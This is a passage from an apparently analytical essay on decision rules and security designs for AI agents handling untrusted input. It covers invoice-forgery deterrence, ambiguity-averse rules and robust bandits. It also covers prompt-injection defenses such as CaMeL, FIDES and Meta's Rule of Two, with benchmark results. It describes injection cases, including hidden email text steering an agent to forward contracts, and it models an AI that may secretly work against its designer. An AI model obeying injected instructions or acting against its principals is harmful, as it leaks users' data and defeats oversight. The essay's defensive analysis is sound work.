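where $\hat v$ may depend on $v$, because forgers can learn from experience how often the agent calls.

### Deterrence

Suppose a forger pays 9 per attempt, gains 900 on success and knows the agent's policy. If the agent verifies a fraction $v$ of invoices with new bank details, the forger's average profit is $900(1-v) - 9$, which is positive only while $v$ is below 99%. Verifying more than 99% of these invoices therefore deters him.

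The probability of forgery thus depends on what the agent does. Suppose 0.1% of such invoices were forgeries last year, when the company's staff called almost every supplier. An agent that treats this rate as fixed will stop calling, because 0.1% is below the threshold for verifying. Each forgery then earns the forger 891, so he sends more. If the agent notices and resumes calling, the forger gives up, the rate falls, and the agent may repeat its mistake.

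Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower sees it and responds. If $b(v)$ is the forger's best response to a verification rate of $v$, the agent should choose

$$\max_v \; U_{\text{agent}}\big(v,\, b(v)\big).$$

A maxmin planner would replace $b(v)$ with the response that harms the agent most. The two calculations agree in a zero-sum game, where the attacker's only aim is to harm the agent, but a forger who wants money stops once forgery is unprofitable. To compare the approaches, suppose that forgeries make up 10% of these invoices if they are profitable and that none arrive otherwise.

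| How the agent chooses | Policy | Forgeries that follow | Average score per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, rate fixed at 0.1% | Pay all | 10% | −90 |
| Stackelberg | Verify 99.1% | None | 8.02 |
| Maxmin, range of 0% to 5% | Verify all | None | 8 |
| Maxmin, range of 0% to 100% | Decline all | None | 0 |

The fixed rate does very badly, but the Stackelberg policy beats verifying everything by only about 0.02 points. Deterrence requires $v$ to exceed $1 - c/G$, which is close to 100% when an attempt costs the forger little. If each attempt cost the forger 450, the agent would need to verify only slightly more than half of the invoices and would score almost 9. Sending an email costs very little, so random checks are unlikely to save an email agent many phone calls. They may save more when an attack takes weeks of preparation, or when a payment limit reduces the forger's possible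 gain.

Deterrence also works only if attackers know or can guess the policy. An attacker who sends the same invoice to thousands of companies responds to how often agents verify invoices on average, so one company's agent has almost no effect on him. A vendor whose agent works for many of those companies has much more influence on him.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the idea to jailbreaking, in which someone words prompts to get a language model to break its safety rules. The defender commits to a response, and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. Solving the whole game is intractable because an attacker could write endlessly many prompts, so the defender simulates a sample of attacks and blocks the paths that lead to a jailbreak. The defender loses a point for a successful jailbreak and nothing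 for blocking a harmless request, so a defender that refused everything would get a perfect score. The payoffs for a working agent would also have to include the value of the work it refuses.

### If the model of the attacker is wrong

Supporters of worst-case planning can reply that this argument depends on knowing the attacker. Suppose the forger gains 1,800 from a success instead of 900. Forgery is then profitable unless the agent verifies more than 99.5% of invoices, so a rate of 99.1% no longer deters him. If forgeries rise to 10%, the agent scores about 6.1 per invoice, compared with 8 if it had verified everything. The designer risked nearly 2 points per invoice to gain 0.02, which makes sense only if the designer was more than 99% sure that the forger's gain was low enough. Verifying everything deters any forger who wants money, and it doesn't require the designer to estimate the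 forger's gain.

A Bayesian can answer that the mistake was to treat the forger's gain as known. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns a probability distribution to that gain, and a sensible distribution again favors caution. Suppose a company receives 100 genuine invoices with new bank details, and ten forgers are each considering one attempt. Each would gain 900 if it succeeded, but an attempt costs six of them 90, three of them 9 and one of them 0.9. A forger who would only break even doesn't try.

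| Share verified | Forgeries sent | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −8,900 |
| 90% | 4 | 417 |
| 99% | 1 | 790 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 800.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 800 |

The forger with the lowest costs is enough to raise the best calling rate to 99.9%, which is hardly different from always calling. When a safe action lowers the agent's score this little, Bayesians and worst-case planners will usually agree. They are more likely to disagree when the agent cannot call. It would then have to decline more than 99% of these invoices to deter a forger with costs of 9, and would earn about 0.1 points per invoice. Whether it should accept more invoices depends on how many forgers there are, and the designer may have little evidence about that.

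Attackers can also influence what the agent learns. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 1%, as if it had seen one forgery among 100 invoices, and updates it as more arrive. After $n$ genuine invoices in a row, its estimate is $1/(100+n)$. After 396, the estimate falls below the threshold for verifying, and the agent stops calling to verify invoices. A forger can wait for this at no expense, because real suppliers send the genuine invoices. If he then gets ten forgeries past the agent before anyone notices, the agent does 9,880 points worse than if it had verified them. It would have to skip the call on 4,940 genuine invoices to make up the loss.

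A better model of the attacker would allow for attackers who wait. The agent could then foresee that forgers would strike as soon as it relaxed, and commit to calling for longer. But it would also have to give less weight to a clean record, and how much less depends on how patient the designer thinks attackers are.

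## The case for rules between the two

A Bayesian agent may stop calling too soon, and a maxmin agent may decline every invoice with new bank details. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules that avoid both extremes by relying neither on a single estimate of the forgery rate nor on the worst case alone.

### Minimax regret

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. An action's regret is its shortfall from the best action available in the same circumstances, and the rule minimizes the largest regret:

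$$\min_a \; \max_{p\in C} \Big[\max_b EU_p(b) - EU_p(a)\Big].$$

If the probability of forgery $q$ can be anything from 0% to 100%, each action's regret is largest at one end of the range. The agent therefore only has to consider two cases, one where the invoice is genuine and one where it is forged.

| Action | Regret if genuine | Regret if forged | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 990 | 990 |
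| Verify | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decline | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the agent verifies the invoice, and it doesn't need to know how common forgery is. Under maxmin, it would decline because verifying can score as low as −2. Minimax regret also counts the 10 points the agent gives up by declining a genuine invoice.

With a narrower range, minimax regret depends on both ends. Suppose $q$ lies between 0% and some upper limit, and the agent must choose one action without randomizing. The agent switches from paying to verifying when the limit passes about 0.2% under maxmin and about 0.4% under minimax regret. If the agent can't call, it starts declining at a limit of 1% under maxmin and 2% under minimax regret.

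The two rules agree only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, though people sometimes confuse them. The leaked credential is one such case. The best available score there is 0 whether the warning is genuine or forged, so an action's regret is its score with the sign reversed. An agent that can't randomize its choice limits the credential under both rules.

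Savage called the worst-case rule, maxmin, "ultra-pessimistic" because it can ignore any amount of evidence. Economist Charles Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* gives an example with two medical treatments. Doctors know the success rate of the old treatment but have only trial results for the new one. A maxmin planner never adopts the new treatment, however well it did in the trial, because any policy that sometimes adopts it would do worse than the old treatment if the new one were inferior. If the new treatment's success rate could be anything, minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment has the better record. An AI agent deciding whether to switch to a new search tool would have good reason to prefer minimax regret.

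### When an unused option changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others, as the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose the agent can also report the sender to the police, which scores 20 if the invoice is forged and −100 if it is genuine.

| Action | Regret if genuine | Regret if forged | Largest regret |
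|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Verify | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Decline | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Report | 110 | 0 | 110 |

The agent now declines the invoice instead of verifying it, although it doesn't report anyone and nothing about verifying or declining has changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option nobody picks shouldn't affect the choice among the rest. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example in which removing an option changes the choice, and notes that this never happens under maxmin. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), violations are very widespread under minimax regret.

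Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that this is no reason to dismiss the rule. If it selects a single action, no other action is at least as good in every state and better in some. He also thinks the context of a decision can matter. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) even treats violations of the principle as the behavior that reveals ambiguity.

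This defense works better for a planner with a fixed list of options than for an agent that finds options in its email. An attacker who mentioned a reward for reporting fraud could stop the agent from paying genuine suppliers. A designer can prevent this by fixing the list of actions and their payoffs in advance. The list can omit any option that is not strictly the best in any state, because such an option doesn't change the regrets of the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a similar condition among the axioms for a version of minimax regret under which an agent keeps to its plans when new data arrive.

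### The Hurwicz rule

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces another compromise to notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. The rule scores an action by a weighted average of its worst and best cases:

$$H(a)=\eta\,\min_{p\in C}EU_p(a)+(1-\eta)\,\max_{p\in C}EU_p(a).$$

The weight $\eta$ on the worst case is 1 for a maxmin planner and 0 for a planner who considers only the best case. In the invoice example with a range from 0% to 100%, paying scores $10-1000\eta$, verifying scores $8-10\eta$ and declining scores 0. These are the original expected values with $\eta$ in place of $q$, so the agent changes its choice at the same thresholds, about 0.2% and 80%.

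If the range is 0% to 5%, the agent acts as if $q$ were $0.05\eta$, so it verifies whenever $\eta$ is above about 4%. As with contamination, a Bayesian could object that the designer has simply chosen a forgery rate. But the rule separates the evidence from the designer's caution, because new records narrow the range without changing $\eta$. Hill criticized maxmin for being unable to make this separation.

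The weight doesn't always behave like a probability, either. In the leaked credential example with a range of 0% to 100%, revoking and ignoring both score $-100\eta$ because each has a different worst state. The agent limits the credential if $\eta$ is above 60%, even though no single probability that the warning is forged would justify limiting it.

The Hurwicz rule also avoids Nehring's objection that a Bayesian's estimate can depend on how many kinds of forger the designer lists. Splitting a state into identical copies doesn't change the best or worst case, so the Hurwicz score stays the same. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve explain that Milnor made this property one of the rule's axioms, on the grounds that someone in complete ignorance has no reason to treat the copies as new possibilities.

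The drawback of the Hurwicz rule is that it uses only each action's best and worst outcomes. Suppose we have no information about which of ten states is likely. One action scores 10 in nine states and −100 in the tenth, while another scores −100 in nine and 10 in the tenth. The rule ranks them equally, but most people would want a good reason before choosing the second.

A designer also has to justify the value of $\eta$. One might try to infer it from people's choices, but Binmore and colleagues had little success doing so in an experiment with decks of colored cards. They varied the known chance of drawing red to find where each participant became indifferent between a known and an unknown bet. They had expected ambiguity aversion to matter more, but assuming that participants treated the two colors with unknown chances as equally likely predicted the answers substantially better than the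 Hurwicz rule did.

A single weight may be the wrong thing to look for anyway. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, cite experiments in which people avoid ambiguity from some sources and seek it from others. They show that a weighted average of the worst and best cases cannot represent this behavior. Their own model has an optimistic self that picks one set of probabilities from a collection $\mathcal{P}$, and a pessimistic self that picks the worst member of that set:

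$$W(a)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\min_{p\in P}\;EU_p(a).$$

An agent that should be warier of new bank details than of delivery times may need similar flexibility, but its designer would then have to justify a collection of sets instead of one number.

### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses all the probabilities the chooser considers relevant, instead of only the extremes. The chooser gives each possible distribution $p$ a weight $\mu(p)$, calculates an action's expected utility under each one, and then averages the results after applying an increasing function $\varphi$:

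$$V(a)=\sum_p \mu(p)\,\varphi\big(EU_p(a)\big).$$

If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, meaning that it flattens as expected utility rises, a drop in expected utility under one distribution lowers an action's overall value more than an equal rise under another raises it. The chooser therefore dislikes actions whose expected utility depends heavily on which distribution is right. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a 20% chance on an expert being the best informed, but trusts that figure less than a 20% chance in a lottery and wants to act more cautiously on it.

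They also derive the case of constant ambiguity aversion, $\varphi(x)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha x}$, where $\alpha$ measures the aversion. Converted back to the original units, the score of an action is

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_p \mu(p)\,e^{-\alpha\,EU_p(a)}.$$

This is the formula for multiplier preferences, but with the exponential applied to the average under each model rather than to each outcome. The agent can therefore distrust its models without becoming more averse to ordinary risk.

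Suppose the agent is 97% confident that forgers are quiet and 0.1% of invoices are forged. It assigns the other 3% probability to a fraud campaign in which 2% of invoices are forged. Paying an invoice is worth 9 in quiet times and −10 during a campaign. Verifying is worth 7.99 in quiet times and 7.8 during a campaign.

| Ambiguity aversion $\alpha$ | Pay | Verify | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 8.43 | 7.98 | Pay |
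| 0.01 | 8.37 | 7.98 | Pay |
| 0.1 | 7.43 | 7.98 | Verify |
| 1 | −6.49 | 7.98 | Verify |
| Infinite (maxmin) | −10 | 7.8 | Verify |

The agent switches to verifying when $\alpha$ passes about 0.06. Verifying scores nearly the same at every $\alpha$ because it does almost as well during a campaign as in quiet times.

The rule requires more information than maxmin does. The designer has to supply the 97% and the 3%, but the original problem was that nobody knew how likely an attack was. A Bayesian who had these figures would combine them into a forgery rate of 0.157% and pay. Supporters of the rule need a reason to distrust the figures and a reason for the exact amount of distrust that $\alpha$ represents.

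The value of $\alpha$ is also hard to observe. The original theory relies on preferences between bets on which distribution is right, but for most questions nobody could settle such bets. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms based on ordinary acts instead, and study the case where the chooser believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. That belief is plausible for a supplier's error rate, but less so for an attacker who changes tactics.

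### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

In June 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Annie Liang of Northwestern University applied the Hurwicz rule to AI in *Friend or Foe*. The paper studies a designer who delegates decisions to an AI without knowing whether the AI shares the designer's goals. In its medical example, treating a patient scores 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0.

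The designer knows the share of patients in each group who would benefit, but only the AI knows how further information about a patient predicts success. The designer can fix how many patients the AI treats in each group and limit how informative the AI's inputs are. In the best case, the AI shares the designer's goals and the unknown relationship between inputs and outcomes is as favorable as possible. In the worst case, the AI tries to minimize the designer's score and the relationship is as harmful as possible. The designer maximizes $\eta$ times the worst-case score plus $1-\eta$ times the best-case score.

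Fudenberg and Liang first consider an AI with unrestricted inputs. The best achievable combinations of best-case and worst-case scores lie on a line with a slope of −1, so every point gained in the best case means a point lost in the worst. A cap on the number of treatments reduces the designer's exposure, but doesn't improve this one-for-one tradeoff. A designer with $\eta$ above one half should ignore the AI's information completely, and one with $\eta$ below one half should rely on it fully.

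Limiting the AI's inputs can do better. In their example, 4/9 of the patients would benefit and $\eta$ is 5/8. The restricted design gives the AI only information under which every patient has at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting.

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrestricted inputs, treat 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Restricted inputs, treat 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

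A hostile AI can no longer pick out patients who are certain not to benefit, but a helpful one can still find patients who certainly will. The designer therefore gains three points in the best case for each point lost in the worst. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best restrictions are always lopsided in this way. If treatment is unlikely to help a group, the designer should let the inputs identify clear successes but may limit how well they identify clear failures. If treatment is likely to help, the designer should do the opposite.

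They also prove that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups where the decision is close, which means a success rate near one half when the stakes are equal. With success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 in three age groups, a designer who becomes more cautious withdraws the AI from the 1/10 group first and the 4/9 group last. When the stakes are unequal, a close decision is one near the break-even probability instead. An agent that can only pay or decline invoices breaks even when the chance that an invoice is genuine is 99%.

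The paper's worst case also resembles an agent hijacked by prompt injection, but the paper doesn't study attackers who write the AI's inputs. This matters because an attacker's email may contain instructions as well as evidence, and the designer would struggle to say how informative the email is. The model also covers only a single round of decisions by an AI that is either completely aligned or completely hostile, and it assumes that the designer knows each group's success rate and can find inputs with any desired limits.

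*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) instead judges delegation by its expected gains. It reaches a compatible conclusion: delegating particular kinds of task can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned, but delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment.

### Learning when some of the feedback is false

The rules so far need a range, a weight or a set of models at the start. An agent that makes the same choice many times may be able to learn how hostile its environment is as it goes along. Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks one of $K$ options and sees only the result of that option. Its regret is now the total amount by which it falls short of the single option that would have done best over all the rounds:

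$$\text{Regret}_T=E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(a_t)\Big]-\min_a E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(a)\Big],$$

where $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss from option $a$ in round $t$, between 0 and 1.

If each option's results follow fixed odds, good algorithms have a regret of about $\sum_a \log T/\Delta(a)$ over $T$ rounds, where $\Delta(a)$ is how much worse option $a$ is than the best one on average. If an attacker can choose every loss, the best possible regret guarantee with $K$ options is about $\sqrt{KT}$, which grows much faster with $T$. Algorithms for fixed odds are easy to fool. A typical one tries each option in turn and drops those that are clearly behind. An attacker who spoils a few early results can get the best option dropped, and the algorithm never tries it again.

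Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, studied the situation in between, with fake reviews and email spam among their examples. Results mostly follow fixed odds, but an attacker can alter them. The total corruption $C$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any option's result. Their algorithm runs several learners side by side:

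1. The first learner makes most of the choices and reaches conclusions quickly, but a little corruption can mislead it.
2. Each further learner acts about half as often as the one before. It therefore encounters a smaller share of the corruption and is harder to mislead.
3. When a slower learner rules out an option, all the faster ones have to drop it too.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most a constant times

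$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{K\,C\,\log(KT/\delta)+\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the best option. The regret is close to the fixed-odds figure when there is no corruption and grows in proportion to $C$, and the designer doesn't need to know $C$ in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that some of this growth is unavoidable. An algorithm that learns quickly under fixed odds must rarely try options that look inferior, so an attacker who makes the best option look bad early on can keep the algorithm away from it for a long time. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved the guarantee to roughly $\sum_a \log T/\Delta(a)+KC$.

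Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, in work they expanded after a 2019 conference paper, found one algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor both under fixed odds and against an attacker who controls every loss. It keeps an estimate $\hat L(a)$ of each option's total loss so far, and in round $t$ picks the option with probability

$$w_t(a)=\frac{4}{\big(\eta_t(\hat L(a)-x)\big)^2},$$

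where $\eta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ and $x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An option that has done badly becomes rare but never disappears, so the algorithm can recover from early deception. With corruption $C$, its regret is at most a constant times

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}+\sqrt{C\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}}.$$

Suppose an agent chooses between two search services a million times, and one is better by 0.1 per search. Zimmert and Seldin's exact bounds limit its total regret to about 750 under fixed odds, 2,400 with a corruption of 1,000, and 5,700 if an attacker controls every result. The first two bounds assume a single best option, though Zimmert and Seldin suspect this assumption is unnecessary.

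The square-root bound is compatible with the proof that regret must grow in proportion to $C$. Zimmert and Seldin bound an average in which good runs can offset bad ones, while Lykouris and colleagues show that a bad run happens with some fixed probability. The bounds also count the altered results as real. But a user doesn't benefit from a fake review, and no algorithm can avoid a loss in proportion to $C$ when it is measured by true results. If an attacker makes a perfect service and a useless one look identical for the first $C$ rounds, the agent can only guess, and it loses $C/2$ on average.

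Zimmert and Seldin also tested Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian method that picks each option with the probability that it is best given the evidence so far. In their simulation, all the options' losses changed over time, but the gaps between them stayed the same. Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while their algorithm's grew only logarithmically. A Bayesian could fairly reply that the method assumed fixed odds, which was wrong here. But a designer who can't rule out such an environment has a reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model.

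### Why the losses must be repeated and recoverable

These guarantees limit the total loss over many rounds, so they are useful only if the agent can tolerate mistakes while it learns. They also assume that no single loss exceeds 1, so designers have to rescale their payoffs to fit. This is harmless for the search services, because a poor result wastes one search. In the invoice example, paying can score from 10 to −990, so one unit of regret equals 1,000 points.

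Suppose 1% of invoices are forged and the agent has to learn whether to pay or verify. Over a million invoices, always paying would lose 7.9 million points more than always verifying. Zimmert and Seldin's bound allows a loss of up to about 5.7 million, so it offers the company little reassurance. The actual loss might be much smaller, but the agent would still have to learn from forged invoices it had paid, and one large theft could bankrupt the company before the average loss fell.

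The algorithms also need the result of each choice before making the next one, whereas a company may not discover a stolen payment for weeks. Regret compares the agent with a fixed action facing the same sequence of losses, so it leaves out the forgeries that a stricter policy would have deterred. The methods are better suited to choosing search services or ranking sources, where the agent soon finds out whether a result was useful. For payments, a designer would first need to cap the loss from a single mistake, especially if nobody can reverse the transfer.

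## The case for limiting what untrusted input can do

Many security engineers would rather design the software around the model so that a stranger's text cannot trigger a serious action, even if it completely fools the model. All of the rules so far have the agent read a suspicious email and then decide how much to trust it. These engineers think that is already too late, because the attacker is writing for the same model that weighs the evidence. If hidden text takes control of that model, the decision rule its developer chose no longer matters.

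Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do fewer things. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, stopped every attack in a fixed set against an agent running GPT-4o-mini. After another AI model improved the attacks over six rounds, using only feedback on whether they worked, 28% of the new attacks succeeded. A better filter might stop those too, but the attacker could then adapt to it.

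### Worst-case reasoning for a few actions

In the language of decision theory, the engineers apply worst-case reasoning to the list of permitted actions and leave the choice within the list to ordinary judgment. Let $x$ be the input the designer trusts, such as the user's request, and let $y$ be text that a stranger may have written. The list $A(x)$ depends only on the trusted input. The agent can use everything it has read to choose from the list:

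$$\max_{a\in A(x)} E\big[u(a,s)\mid x,y\big].$$

If an attacker takes over that choice, the score still cannot fall below

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\;\min_s\; u(a,s).$$

In the invoice example, an agent that can pay, verify or decline can score as low as −990. Suppose the designer blocks payments to new bank details until the supplier confirms them by phone. The agent can now only verify or decline, and its lowest possible score is −2. It can still estimate the probability of forgery to choose between the two, but a bad estimate can no longer lead to a stolen payment.

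The designer doesn't need to know the forgery rate to get this protection, but does need some idea of it to decide whether the protection is worthwhile. If 0.1% of these invoices are forged, the agent averages 7.99 points instead of 9. Without the phone call, it could only decline, and the company would give up all 9 points. Syed and colleagues sort deployments by how bad and how reversible a failure would be, from irreversible harm down to errors that people can easily check. Strict limits are easiest to justify where the harm is irreversible.

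### Six design patterns

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Summarize my three newest emails and send the summary to my manager, Dana." One of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward the user's contracts to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads those instructions while it has full access to the mailbox, so it may follow them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that limit such attacks:

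- An action selector translates the request into a choice from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results. It could forward the three emails to Dana, but it couldn't summarize them.
- A plan-then-execute agent fixes its steps before it reads any email. The hidden text can't add a second message to the plan, but it can change what the message to Dana contains.
- A map-reduce agent gives each email to a separate model without tools, which returns an answer too limited to carry an instruction, such as yes or no. This works for finding which emails contain invoices, but not for writing a summary.
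- A dual-LLM agent has one model that plans and uses tools and a quarantined model that reads the emails but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the summary under a label, and the planning model can send the labeled text to Dana without seeing it.
- A code-then-execute agent writes its whole plan as a computer program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- A context-minimizing agent deletes the user's request after acting on it, in case the user pasted in an attacker's text. This wouldn't help with text hidden in an email.

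### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working version of the code-then-execute design. Based on the description by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it would handle the email task as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches three emails, has them summarized and sends the result to Dana.
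2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails as values that the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model writes the summary. If the hidden text fools this model, the result is a bad summary.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and whether the designer's policy allows the call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

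The hidden text cannot add a step to the program, but it may be able to influence which existing steps the program takes, for example if the program contacts Dana only when an email mentions a deadline.

This protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applications to a coworker. One agent read the applications from a database, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to the third, which could send messages and treated everything it received as instructions from its user. When the database contained an injected request, the third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels.

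### Information-flow control

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach labels to all the data an agent handles. One label $T$ records whether the data is trusted, and another label $R$ lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read the result:

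$$T(x,y)=T(x)\wedge T(y),\qquad R(x,y)=R(x)\cap R(y).$$

Software then checks before each tool call that any decision to take a consequential action depends only on trusted data, and that everyone who receives information has permission to read it.

Under the first policy, an ordinary agent that has read the three emails can't send anything, even to Dana. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, much as the dual-LLM design does. The decision to write to Dana then depends only on the user's request, although the message contains untrusted text. The second policy would still block the message if Dana had no permission to read the original emails. A designer could drop the second policy and rely on the first, assuming that a user who asks to share something means to share it.

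FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information affect the plan. Suppose the user wants the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if any email contains a meeting request. A quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the policy can accept that answer because a single bit is unlikely to carry an instruction. An attacker could put a false meeting in the calendar this way but couldn't make the agent forward the contracts.

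### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because nobody has to track each piece of data. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these three properties unless a person supervises it:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The email task needs all three. The designer could let the agent read emails only from trusted senders, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. Cutting off private data would make the task impossible because the agent would lose access to the mailbox. Meta warns that people may approve drafts without checking them, and presents the rule as a supplement to other security measures.

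All four designs in this table can stop the agent from sending contracts to an outsider, but they leave the attacker with different options.

| Design | When Dana gets the summary | What the hidden text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Always | Change the summary |
| CaMeL | If the policy allows it | Change the summary or influence which planned steps run |
| FIDES | If Dana may read the emails, or the designer drops that policy | Change the summary or a short answer the plan depends on |
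| Rule of Two | If Dana is a trusted recipient, or a person approves | Send Dana other private data, or mislead the person approving |

### Security and benign utility on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 35 attacker goals, which testers hide in the material the agent reads. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and none on agents that used their policies. However, they treated a type of data as untrusted only if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a designer in the real world has no list of the attacks to expect.

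The policies also lowered benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A better model recovered some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

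Ma and colleagues compared CaMeL with later systems on the banking, Slack and travel tasks, using attacks that adapted to each defense. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, accepts a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if it can trace the value to the user.

| Defense | Benign utility, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success | Benign utility, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success |
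|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |

CaMeL protected GPT-4o-mini best, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without a defense. With GPT-5.4-mini, Progent and ROPE were about as secure as CaMeL and much more useful. The ranking may not hold for other tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense, 43.3% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent.

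Another later system, *AgentSys* (2026), changes how an agent manages its memory. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 0.8%. Its benign utility was 64.4%, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. The attacks came from a different test than those in the table above, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Stronger models lose less benign utility under CaMeL. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced GPT-4.1's benign utility from 78.4% to 38.1%, but GPT-5.5's only from 86.6% to 73.2%. It also reduced average attack success across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The separate channels for instructions and data reduced average attack success to zero, but lowered GPT-5.5's benign utility further, to 66.0%.

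GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL reduced its utility without measurably improving its security. The test used a fixed set of attacks, though, and the researchers note that adaptive attackers in a large competition had some success against every leading model tested. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in *ToolFence* (2026), because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool requests.

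### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The most serious objection is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and the recipient open. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the actions open, so an agent that has to fix its plan before reading the list can't carry it out.

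These open requests are also the most vulnerable to attack. Without a defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, 63.9% when it left details open and 87.5% when it left the actions open. A designer who forbids requests that leave the actions open gives up some useful work but also removes the cases where these attacks succeeded most often.

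FIDES failed many of AgentDojo's banking tasks for this reason. In one, the agent must read a notice from the user's landlord and follow its instructions. Once the agent has read the notice, the policy blocks the payment, as Costa and colleagues intended. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures also came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes an agent discovers that it needs an extra step only after seeing a result, and CaMeL's program can't add one.

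A designer can relax the rules for some senders. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a company could trust Dana's emails and let the agent follow instructions in them. Anyone who stole Dana's password could then instruct the agent too. The designer could have a person approve each action instead, but would lose much of the benefit of automation.

### Writing and maintaining the policies

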